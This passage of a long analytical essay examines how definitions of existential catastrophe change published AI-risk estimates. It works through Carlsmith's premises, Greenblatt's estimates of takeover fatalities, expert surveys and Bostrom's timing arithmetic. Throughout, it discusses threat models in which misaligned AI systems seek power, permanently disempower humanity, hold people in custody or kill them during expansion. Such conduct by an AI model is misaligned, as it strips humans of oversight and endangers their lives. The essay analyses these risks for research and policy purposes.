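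Gustafsson and Kosonen start with a treatment that stops ageing. People would still die of injuries and illnesses. If everyone kept the annual risk of death that Americans aged 30 to 31 faced in 2019, about 0.13%, life expectancy would be roughly 770 years (1/0.0013), and about 27% of people would live for a thousand years. The calculation leaves out wars and global catastrophes and holds the other risks constant.

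They then count anything more than a hundred years away as the far future. If the treatment works, a thirty-year-old can expect about 94 years of life in the next century and 676 after it. Otherwise, they can expect about 50 years, all within the century. The far future therefore contains more than half of the person's expected years if the treatment has more than about an 8% chance of working. At an 8% chance, custody that allowed only the ordinary 50 years would have a loss share of about 54%, which meets a threshold of 50% but is well short of 90%.

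Using 770 years instead of 1,400 in the earlier example gives a baseline of 405 years. Custody limited to 40 years then loses 90.1% of the baseline, which only just counts as a catastrophe. The earlier figure of 94% was also close to the threshold, so a fairly modest change in assumptions could change that conclusion.

A person may also have less of a stake in their life many centuries from now, since by then they may have forgotten nearly everything about their present life. Gustafsson and Kosonen consider a view on which our concern for a later self depends on psychological connections, such as memory, that gradually weaken. If each year's self keeps 99% of the previous year's psychology, the first year counts for 0.99 of a full year, the second for 0.99<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Even an endless life is then worth only 99 full years to the person now. On these assumptions, 1,400 years are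 worth about 99 and 40 years about 33. The baseline falls to 66, and 40-year custody loses only about half of it.

Uploading, which means scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer, could have much larger effects. A simulation might last far longer than a body, and there could be many copies. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that two simulations that enjoy three good years each are better for the original person than one that enjoys four. They start with the single simulation and add a second that runs for one year, which seems to make things no worse for the person. They then shorten the first by one year and lengthen the second by two, which seems to make things better and gives the two three-year simulations. If the benefits of copies add up in this way, a person's interests could depend overwhelmingly on the far future.

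Whether people would survive being uploaded depends on what survival is. Many philosophers think it depends on psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memories and other mental connections. Others think it requires the continued existence of the same brain. Suppose that AI systems upload everyone, discard the bodies and treat the simulations well. If the simulations are conscious, people might have gained immensely on the psychological view. On the physical view, the AI systems have killed everyone, which is a catastrophe by either definition.

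Thornley sketches an argument against person-affecting views, which make our obligations depend on whether a person in one situation is identical to a person in another. Perhaps there is no fact about whether they are identical, and we can only choose how to use the words. If so, it seems wrong for our obligations to depend on that choice. Thornley has some sympathy for this argument but doesn't rely on it. At the least, it seems odd that a choice about words could determine whether the AI systems had caused a catastrophe.

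Gustafsson and Kosonen do not think these technologies are likely to work, but a small chance can still dominate the calculation. If people have a one-in-a-thousand chance of living for a million years and otherwise live for 40, their life expectancy is about 1,040 years, and custody that limits them to 40 years has a loss share of 96%. Yet 999 people in a thousand would have lived for only 40 years anyway. Some will conclude that very small probabilities should not carry so much weight. Gustafsson and Kosonen reply that people who depart from expected utility theory are vulnerable to sequences of trades that leave them worse off for certain.

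If prudential longtermism holds for enough existing people, person-affecting utilitarianism leads to longtermism as well. Extinction in the distant future would then matter because it would kill people alive today who had lived until then. In practice, unlike the usual kind of longtermism, this kind gives priority to research on life extension. Gustafsson and Kosonen note that it also favors accepting more existential risk from AI, because faster progress in AI plausibly improves existing people's chances of receiving life-extending treatments in time.

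### How bad would captivity have to be?

So far we have assumed that the captives live as well as they otherwise would. To account for quality of life, we can multiply years of life by well-being per year, where 1 is the well-being people would otherwise have and 0 is that of a life no better than being dead.

If the baseline is 40 years and captivity also lasts 40 years, the loss share exceeds 90% only if each captive year is worth less than 0.1, which would be a very bad life. People in a decent prison, with friends, books and some hope, would probably be well above that. A baseline of 720 years makes the test much easier to meet. Even if the captives' 40 years were 1.8 times as good as free ones, they would still lose 90%. If the AI systems gave their captives 1,400 years against that same baseline, each year would have to be worth less than about 0.05 to meet the test.

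How much the loss of autonomy matters depends partly on what kind is lost. Most people today have almost no influence over the future of humanity, so losing that influence might barely change their daily lives. Losing the freedom to choose their own work, friends or home would be much worse. If autonomy of every kind made up 30% of a person's well-being and the AI systems took all of it, the loss share with equal lifespans would be only 30%.

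Some philosophers would reject this way of adding things up. Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, describes a view that distinguishes higher goods, perhaps autonomy and meaning, from lower goods, perhaps sensual pleasure. On this view, a life with more of the higher goods is always better, however much pleasure the other life contains. If captives had even slightly less autonomy and meaning than free people, no amount of comfort could make their lives as good.

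That would make custodial survival worse than freedom, but not necessarily a catastrophe. Well-being would consist of two numbers, but the loss-share formula takes only one. We could apply it to the higher goods alone, but captives who still had friendships and projects of their own might keep more than a tenth of those goods. Thornley also points out that views like this can imply that a single good life is better than any number of lives that are only slightly worse.

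Existing people also care about what happens after they die. Commenters on the online version of Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, discuss people's wish for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. If fulfilling such wishes is part of well-being, a ban on children harms people alive now, even if it doesn't harm the people who are never born. Gustafsson and Kosonen mention a related idea from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, that many of our activities have value for us only because later generations will continue them. If so, extinction a century from now would make life worse today. But the loss would reach 90% only if people lost most of the point of living while they were still alive.

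Lives can also be worse than death. Bostrom mentions the possibility of "hellish severity" beyond the crushing harms on his chart, but leaves it aside. The formula can include such lives by giving their years a negative value, which can raise the loss share above 100%.

Very long lives make this possibility more serious. Suppose that people would otherwise have 40 good years, and that a takeover has a 95% chance of giving them the same 40 years and a 5% chance of giving them 1,400 years of misery, each as bad as an ordinary year is good. Their expected total is 38 − 70, or −32 years. The loss share is 180%, so this takeover is almost twice as bad for them as immediate death, although it will probably leave them comfortable. A definition based on deaths would exclude it because it doesn't shorten anyone's life.

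### People who do not exist yet

It seems arbitrary to ignore a child who will be born next month whatever anyone does. A broader person-affecting view also counts *necessary people*, whose existence does not depend on the choice or event being assessed. At first this makes little difference to how the view assesses custodial survival. If the AI systems let pregnancies continue, children already conceived would be born with or without a takeover, so they would count as necessary people. But there are only about a hundred million of them at any time, a little over 1% of the number of people alive.

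An AI takeover would change who is born later, because even small changes in people's lives affect when they have children and with whom. Most captives born a few years after the takeover would never have existed without it, so they cannot complain that it made them worse off, provided that their lives are worth living.

Many philosophers find this too permissive. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, discusses a choice between creating three people with slightly good lives and creating three different people with much better ones. On a *narrow* view, nobody in the first group has a complaint, since the alternative for them was not to exist. On a *wide* view, we generally ought to create the people with better lives. Thomas sketches a wide view that compares two futures in three steps:

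- It compares the total well-being of people who exist in both futures.
- It compares the well-being of equal numbers of the people who exist in only one.
- If the larger population contains extra people, it counts them only if they would have bad lives.

This view gives a surprising result for custodial survival. Suppose that a free humanity would have 10<sup>17</sup> descendants, and that under AI control the same number of people would live half as well. Custody is then worse than freedom by the equivalent of 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> good lives, because the two populations are the same size. Extinction is worse than freedom by at most eight billion lives, because the view doesn't count the absence of extra people with good lives as a loss. So custody seems more than six million times as bad as extinction. Yet custody is better when the two are compared directly, since existing people stay alive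 and their descendants' lives are still worth living.

No single scale of value can produce both results, so the loss-share formula does not work for this view. Thomas notes more generally that, on such views, even if we ought to choose *A* over *B* and *B* over *C*, it may not follow that we ought to choose *A* over *C*. Standard expected utility theory assumes that it does. For choices between two options, Thomas proposes principles that extend a theory from certain to uncertain outcomes. Applied to the wide view, these principles use the expected number of people in each group and their expected total well-being.

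Thomas tries to work out the *asymmetry*, the idea that we ought not to create people who would have bad lives but need not create people who would have good ones. Someone who accepts it can still regard extinction this century as terrible, because it would kill about eight billion people. But on this view, we have no duty to prevent extinction for the sake of the 10<sup>16</sup> or more people who might otherwise have lived.

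Thomas is unconvinced by the worry that the asymmetry makes extinction desirable. The worry arises because any long future will contain some bad lives, and the people who live them will have a complaint, whereas people who never exist will not. Thomas replies that the good lives in that future may justify creating it, even if we are not required to create it. What Thomas calls a *soft* view also permits people alive now to make some sacrifices so that good future lives can exist, while a *hard* view forbids this.

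The far future can still matter a great deal on these views. Thomas concludes that many versions would require the present generation to make sacrifices to reduce the number and severity of bad lives in the future. On such a view, a takeover that left everyone now alive comfortable but billions of their descendants miserable could be far worse than extinction, yet a definition that considered only present people's interests would not count it as a catastrophe.

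### Does the verdict change as people are born?

A definition that refers to "people alive now" covers a different group of people each day. Suppose a disaster kills everyone two hundred years from now. If nobody alive today can live that long, the disaster's loss share is 0 for us but 100% for the people it kills.

Greaves's definition is also relative to a time and an evaluator, because people have different evidence. A takeover that everyone has known about for years no longer changes anyone's expectations, so Greaves suggests judging it by the probabilities that held before it happened. This relativity is easier to accept than relativity to whose interests count, because two people who share all their evidence should assign similar probabilities, whatever the date. They could still disagree about the disaster if one counts only the people of this century and the other only those of the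 next.

Very long lives would reduce the disagreement but not remove it. Suppose again that people alive now have an even chance of living another 40 years or another 1,400 on average, and that those with the longer lives face the same small risk of death every year. Extinction in two hundred years would then deprive people alive now of about 84% of their expected remaining years. That would count as a catastrophe for them if the threshold were a loss of 50%, but not if it were 90%.

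We could stop the verdict from depending on who is judging by counting the people alive when the event happens. Extinction would then be a catastrophe whether it happened tomorrow or in two hundred years. But this definition would not suit someone who cares only about people alive today, because they would have to call the later extinction a catastrophe while seeing no reason to prevent it.

This repair also fails to count slow decline as a catastrophe. Suppose a takeover leaves the captives as well off as before, but the AI systems then make life 20% worse once in each generation. The people alive at each step lose at most 20% of their expected well-being, so no step comes close to being a catastrophe. After eleven steps, people live less than 9% as well as the first captives did. The takeover is not a catastrophe either if the first captives die before conditions become much worse. People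 born near the end could not complain that the takeover had harmed them, because without it they would never have been born.

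## How much of a published AI risk estimate depends on the definition?

Two people who disagree about whose lives count can still agree about how likely an AI takeover is, since their values don't affect what the AI systems will do. The definition matters when someone reports a single figure for the risk of "existential catastrophe" or "doom", because they have to decide which outcomes to include.

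To see what a change of definition does to such a figure, it helps to split it in two. Let *D* be permanent disempowerment by AI, and let *C* be a catastrophe that AI causes, on whichever definition we prefer. Then:

*P*(*C*) = *P*(*D*) × *P*(*C* | *D*) + *P*(not *D*) × *P*(*C* | not *D*)

*P*(*C* | *D*) is the probability that disempowerment, if it happens, will be a catastrophe. It is close to 1 for people who define catastrophes by lost potential and expect the AI systems to do little of value. It may be much lower for people who count deaths, because some takeovers would end in custodial survival. The rest of the sum covers AI disasters in which humans keep control. Counting deaths makes this part larger by including disasters from which humanity would later recover, so the total could be higher or lower than under the lost-potential definition.

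### Carlsmith's six premises

Most published estimates are single numbers that readers can't break down into parts. An exception is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It divides the argument for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people.

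| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
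| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

These are Carlsmith's figures from April 2021. In a May 2022 note, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the separate premises.

The estimates leading to the 5.4% concern what AI systems people will build and what those systems will then do, so someone who gives no weight to unborn people has no reason to change them. Only the 95% depends on how existential catastrophe is defined. Carlsmith, loosely following Ord, defines it as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures our civilisation could realistically reach. He also invites readers to substitute their own definition.

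Carlsmith gives only brief reasons for the 95% and admits that he hasn't thought about this probability very much. He thinks the premise could be false if the AI systems that took power created a good future anyway. Some people expect this because they think all sufficiently intelligent minds will come to share the same goals, perhaps because those goals are objectively right. Carlsmith disagrees, and points out that if you program an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not lead it to see that it ought to win. He finds it harder to say whether AI systems might be kind for strategic reasons, as a form of cooperation, but thinks it unwise to rely on this if they are much more powerful than we are. He also mentions that the systems might be conscious and enjoy their existence, or might share some of our values, but doesn't pursue these possibilities.

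Carlsmith adds that sharing power with AI may eventually be the right path, but that we should choose it deliberately and knowingly. This is a good reason to object to an involuntary takeover, but it doesn't by itself show that the future after one would be worth little.

None of these reasons depends on anyone dying. The 95% is a judgement about the value of the long-run future, so people who care only about those alive now need a different number. If they define a catastrophe by deaths, that number is the probability that disempowerment kills most people.

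| Probability in the last premise | Result with the 2021 figures | Result if Carlsmith's total is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (Carlsmith's own, about potential) | 5.1% | 10% |
| 90% (kills most people) | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 50% (kills most people) | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 20% (kills most people) | 1.1% | 2.1% |

The 90%, 50% and 20% figures are illustrative because Carlsmith did not estimate how many people would die. The right-hand column also assumes that his entire 2022 increase came from the first five premises.

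At the lowest of these values, the estimate falls to about a fifth of what it was, but the rest of the argument is even less certain. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all his premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was on his mind. Two people estimating the chance of lost potential could easily differ by more than the definition accounts for.

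A definition based on lost prospects would often give a result between the two. Suppose half of all takeovers kill most people, and in half of the others the survivors miss out on very long lives. Three-quarters of takeovers would then be catastrophes, and the 2021 estimate would be 4.1%.

We can make these substitutions only because Carlsmith kept the judgement about value separate. His appendix gives a shorter version of the argument, with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, that reaches nearly the same total. The 20% is the probability that misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. It combines the chance of a takeover with a view about how bad one would be, so a reader with a different definition would not know how to adjust it.

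### How many people would a takeover kill?

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, is one of the few attempts to estimate how many people an AI takeover would kill. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about 50% of the people now alive in expectation and would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

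Greenblatt defines his terms precisely. A takeover means that misaligned AIs gain effectively all power, unless they acquire it from humans through deals that they then honour. Extinction means that every human dies within 300 years because of the takeover. "Death" includes changing someone into a very different person without their informed consent, and uploading people who would object to it on reflection. Others might count some of these outcomes as survival.

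Most of Greenblatt's reasoning is about the AIs' industrial expansion. He thinks it would kill everyone, for example by boiling the oceans, if the AIs did not care about humans at all and nobody gave them a reason to spare us. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources that the AIs could eventually reach, so even a slight wish to do so might be enough. The AIs might acquire that wish in training, or they might expect other powerful beings, such as aliens they later meet, to reward them for sparing us.

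Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs have at least a slight motivation of this kind at about 85%. If they do, he thinks there is about a 20% chance that it fails to protect people, because the AIs are impatient, compete too fiercely with each other, or never act on it. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a slight motivation exists and is enough. After some adjustments, mainly for AIs that care about humans much more than slightly, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

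He then adds other causes of death. AIs might want to kill people or alter them, which he thinks contributes an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction. Killing people might also help the AIs take or keep power. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects killing for this reason to cause the deaths of about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. The total chance of extinction is about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, so the expected share of deaths is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

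This average does not show how often a takeover kills most people. A takeover that always killed half of humanity would have the same average as one that killed everyone half the time and nobody otherwise. But Greenblatt's figures do limit the chance that a takeover kills more than 90% of people. It must be at least 25%, because that is the chance of extinction alone. In the cases without extinction, an average of 35% means that deaths can exceed 90% at most 39% of the time. The overall chance is therefore between 25% and 54%. Putting these limits into Carlsmith's 2021 calculation gives a risk of between 1.4% and 2.9% that AI takes over and kills more than 90% of people by 2070. This range combines two people's guesses from four years apart, so it is only a rough guide.

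The 85% may be the weakest step. One reader of the Redwood version accepts the general argument but puts the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. If 15% is right, and a slight motivation still fails a fifth of the time, industrial expansion could kill nearly everyone in up to 88% of takeovers. Carlsmith's 5.4% would then become 4.8%, so counting deaths instead of lost potential would hardly change the estimate.

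In the comments on another copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a reader questions whether an AI that cared slightly about humans would give them a small share of its resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. An AI that slightly preferred to keep humans alive might likewise choose an extra galaxy over them every time. Greenblatt replies that he means the kind of caring that makes an agent give up a billionth of its resources. He thinks humans have it, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Others in the discussion doubt that this human trait would carry over to a superintelligence. The disagreement is about how AI systems would make choices, so adopting a particular theory of value can't settle it.

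Greenblatt also says that, on typical worldviews, whether a takeover kills 25% or 90% of people in expectation shouldn't change people's actions much. That makes sense if the main loss is the long-run future, which he thinks a takeover would probably damage badly in either case. The claim is hard to accept for someone who counts only existing people and expects them to live ordinary lifespans, because going from 25% to 90% would more than triple most of the loss they care about.

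Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, says in the comments on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) that he puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35% and mostly agrees with Greenblatt about deaths. Taken at face value, these beliefs imply about an 18% chance that a takeover in that period kills any given person, and about a 9% chance that it leads to extinction. With the same beliefs, Shlegeris could therefore report the risk from AI takeover as 35%, 18% or 9%, depending on whether he defines it as the chance of takeover, of a given person's death or of extinction.

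### Disasters from which humanity would recover

If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed 95% of people, and the survivors rebuilt civilisation over the next few centuries, the disaster would count towards a risk estimate based on deaths but not one based on lost potential. The same is true of Parfit's war that kills 99% of people.

Carlsmith's figures allow for some such disasters. He gives a 13.5% chance to AI systems seeking power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage, but only 5.4% to permanent disempowerment. In the remaining 8.1%, the systems do this damage but humans keep or regain control. If half of all takeovers kill most people, counting deaths reduces his estimate from 5.1% to 2.7%. To bring it back up to 5.1%, the failed bids for power would have to kill most people about 30% of the time. That seems far too often, because $1 trillion is a low threshold. Carlsmith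 notes that it is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Still, Greenblatt points out that failed bids could kill many people, and that measures which do not prevent a takeover in the long run could prevent some of these deaths.

Deliberate misuse, which Carlsmith leaves out, could make a bigger difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 2% chance that somebody uses AI to cause a pandemic that kills most people, and a 90% chance that humanity would recover from it. If we define existential catastrophe as lost potential, this adds 0.2 percentage points to Carlsmith's 5.1%, for a total of 5.3%. If we instead count deaths, and assume that half of takeovers kill most people, it adds 2 points to 2.7%, for a total of 4.7%. The totals are close, but takeovers make up 96% of the first and only 57% of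 the second, so two people could publish nearly the same number and be worried about quite different things.

### What surveys and forecasters have asked

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the results of the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. The questions about extinction asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". There were three versions, which the group assigned at random:

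- One asked about this outcome as a result of "future AI advances". The median answer was 5%.
- Another asked about it as a result of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median was 10%.
- The last repeated the question about AI advances but added "within the next 100 years". The median was 5%.

The question about losing control describes a narrower event than the question about AI advances in general, so its probability cannot be higher, yet its median answer was twice as high. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Since a few words can change the answer this much, it would be unwise to read much into small differences between surveys.

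Everyone also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The median probability of an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcome was 5%. This was close to the other answers, so Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may mostly have been thinking of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, says it isn't clear how much of the 5% is extinction, though there is some evidence that the share is low. Some respondents wrote in about other risks, and AI researchers often seem more worried about those. We therefore cannot recalculate the survey result as we did Carlsmith's estimate. A researcher who answered 5% might have meant a 5% chance that everyone dies, or almost no chance of that and a 5% chance of custodial survival.

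People often leave out the second half of the question when they report the answers. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the mean answer for the next hundred years, 14.4%, as an "extinction risk".

Later surveys have also combined extinction and disempowerment. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a slightly reworded version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the mean was 50.5% and the median answer fell in the 40–60% range. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most AI researchers, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023.

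In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports a median of 25% and a mean of 34% among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. This wording drops "similarly" and "severe", so read literally it includes even comfortable captivity. But some respondents didn't read it that way. One did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put extinction below 10%, added a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and noted that disempowerment might not make the future bad. The 25% median therefore combines answers to several different questions.

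In December 2025, *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked readers of a forum for effective altruists what was the mildest scenario they would still call doom. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything humans can.) About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment. This is surprising because the definition based on potential is well known on the forum, though 21 people are too few to generalise from. A dozen people also estimated the probability of mass loss of life from AGI. The median was 15%, as was the median for disempowerment without mass deaths. One respondent gave 15% to mass deaths and 60% to disempowerment without them, so that person's probability of doom is 15% if only mass deaths count and 75% if disempowerment counts too.

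In its 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute defined extinction as a fall in the world population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Custodial survival with eight billion captives would meet neither definition. If AI systems kept only a thousand people alive on a space station, a scenario in the December poll, the institute would count this as extinction, but Greenblatt would not. The institute's catastrophe threshold of 10%, or about 800 million people, is also much lower than one that requires most people to die.

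Grace and colleagues report that the tournament's median for AI causing extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in predicting world events). The experts' 3% is lower than the 5% in the AI Impacts survey, but the difference is not a reliable estimate of the risk of disempowerment, because different people answered in different years and AI Impacts produced a gap at least as large by changing a few words. The institute that ran the tournament has since started a regular panel of AI experts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first three rounds covered AI progress, scientific discovery, and adoption and social effects, so they did not replace the extinction figures.

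*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports a more recent forecast from Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate predictions. The mean estimate in March 2026 was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. The paper also quotes a warning that such forecasts are probably too optimistic, because no forecaster would be alive to lose points if humanity died out.

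Ord estimates about a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years, and about one in six from all risks combined. His definition includes unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. Growiec and Prettner report both figures as probabilities of human extinction, although their paper quotes Ord's broader definition a few pages earlier. Ord's AI estimate can be compared with Carlsmith's, which uses nearly the same definition but covers a shorter period and only AI systems that seek power. To compare it with the 3% from Metaculus, we would need to know how much of Ord's one in ten is the probability of extinction.

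### The public statements of 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Over the following months, several well-known AI researchers publicly gave estimates of the risk, and most readers saw their figures without any definitions.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that he expects humans to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. He added, "If that happens then most people could die." In November, according to Forbes Australia, he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

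| Who | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Human extinction | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Shlegeris | AI takeover | Next ten years | About 35% |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | Next three years | "High risk" |
| Christiano, September | Most people die, if humans lose control of superintelligence | None given | "Could" |
| AI safety leaders (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | 25% |
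| Metaculus (mean) | Extinction or near-extinction from AI | By 2100 | About 3% |

We can compare two of these figures directly if one outcome includes the other. Anyone who gives extinction within a decade a probability over 10% must give at least that probability to extinction by 2100, and to extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Hubinger's figure is therefore consistent with the safety leaders' 25%, but it contradicts the 3% on Metaculus and is even further from the superforecasters' 0.38%. Changing the definition would not remove that disagreement, because all of these estimates are for extinction or something very close to it.

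Shlegeris's risk estimate is far higher than Hubinger's, mostly because of the outcome Shlegeris chose. His 35% for takeover corresponds to about 9% for extinction, using Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that takeover leads to extinction. This is approximate because Greenblatt counts extinctions up to 300 years after a takeover, and fewer would happen within the decade.

Christiano's statements are harder to classify. In November he spoke about takeover and gave no number, so his remark neither supports nor contradicts Hubinger's claim about extinction. In September he treated deaths as something that could follow a permanent loss of control, but he didn't say how likely they were. His warning about takeover gives most of the information needed by someone who cares about humanity's potential, but someone who cares only about people alive today also needs to know the probability of those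 deaths.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has often given 10–25% for the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his fuller explanation, in which he combines failures of the AI itself with harm that people, organisations or countries might do with it. The figure could include both a deadly pandemic from which humanity fully recovers and a bloodless takeover. He gives no breakdown, so the figure cannot be converted from one definition of existential catastrophe to another.

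Journalists tend to call all of these numbers *p(doom)*, short for the probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* defines it as a person's best estimate of how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe or some other doomsday. The article warns that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. It then lists figures from several people without saying which of these each person meant.

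Researchers do this too. Growiec and Prettner describe p(doom) in a footnote as typically the probability of human extinction this century, and later as the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment. They calculate it with a formula:

*p*(doom) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>)*p*<sub>4</sub>

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work, *p*<sub>2</sub> that it takes over, *p*<sub>3</sub> that its goals are misaligned from the start, and *p*<sub>4</sub> that an AI whose goals start out good cannot correct them when they later go wrong. If all four are 50%, p(doom) is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner choose other values to match published estimates, including Amodei's 10–25% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. But Amodei's figure includes misuse by humans, which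 the formula leaves out, and the superforecasters were asked only about extinction.

The formula also has no separate term for the case in which misaligned AI takes over and people survive in reasonable comfort. To count only takeovers that kill most people, we would have to multiply the result by the probability that a takeover does so. If that probability were also 50%, the estimate would fall from 19% to about 9%.

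## How does the best timing of advanced AI depend on who counts?

Delaying advanced AI might make it safer, but people will die while they wait for the medicine it could bring. If only people alive now count, those deaths may be the main harm of delay. On the total view, these deaths hardly matter, because nearly everyone who could benefit has not been born yet.

### Why the total view favours long delays

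In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by not yet using the energy of the stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of more than 10<sup>13</sup> potential lives. If computers powered by the stars could run simulated people, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives per second.

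Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety first, even though the value lost through delay seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of their potential value, while an existential catastrophe could waste all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than one in a billion.

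Bostrom also considered a person-affecting version of utilitarianism. If nobody alive now will live long enough to benefit from space colonization, extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each person. Bostrom thought extinction would then be a disaster on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

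However, he thought it overconfident to give less than about a 1% chance that some people alive now will live that long. Since they might then live for billions of years, even a 1% chance could matter enormously. The technology would have to arrive before they died, so a person-affecting utilitarian should care about speed as well as safety, and weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a global catastrophe. A total utilitarian should choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict.

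### How much risk is worth taking?

Bostrom's 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts numbers on that balance. It sets the impersonal view aside and looks for the timing that is best for people alive now. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He prefers this to some writers' comparison with Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play Russian roulette are safe, whereas people without superintelligence will still die of something else.

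He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it:

- Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average. Global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73, and the median age is a little over 30.
- With superintelligence, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy is then 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

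Suppose that a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once and otherwise succeeds. It increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true whenever *x* is below 97%. More generally, let *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> be the annual risk of death before and after a successful launch, and let *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> be the quality of life before and after. Launching is then better than never launching if:

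*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub> × *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*q*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>0</sub>)

The table gives the break-even risk for two life expectancies.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives and doesn't improve them, the break-even risk is one in three. The 97% figure therefore depends on a very large medical advance. Bostrom told a reader that he picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily as an illustration, but he considers it conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents or let people upload their minds.

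It also depends on valuing a year of life centuries from now the same as one next year. Some people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, by Bostrom's method, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%.

### When is the best time to launch?

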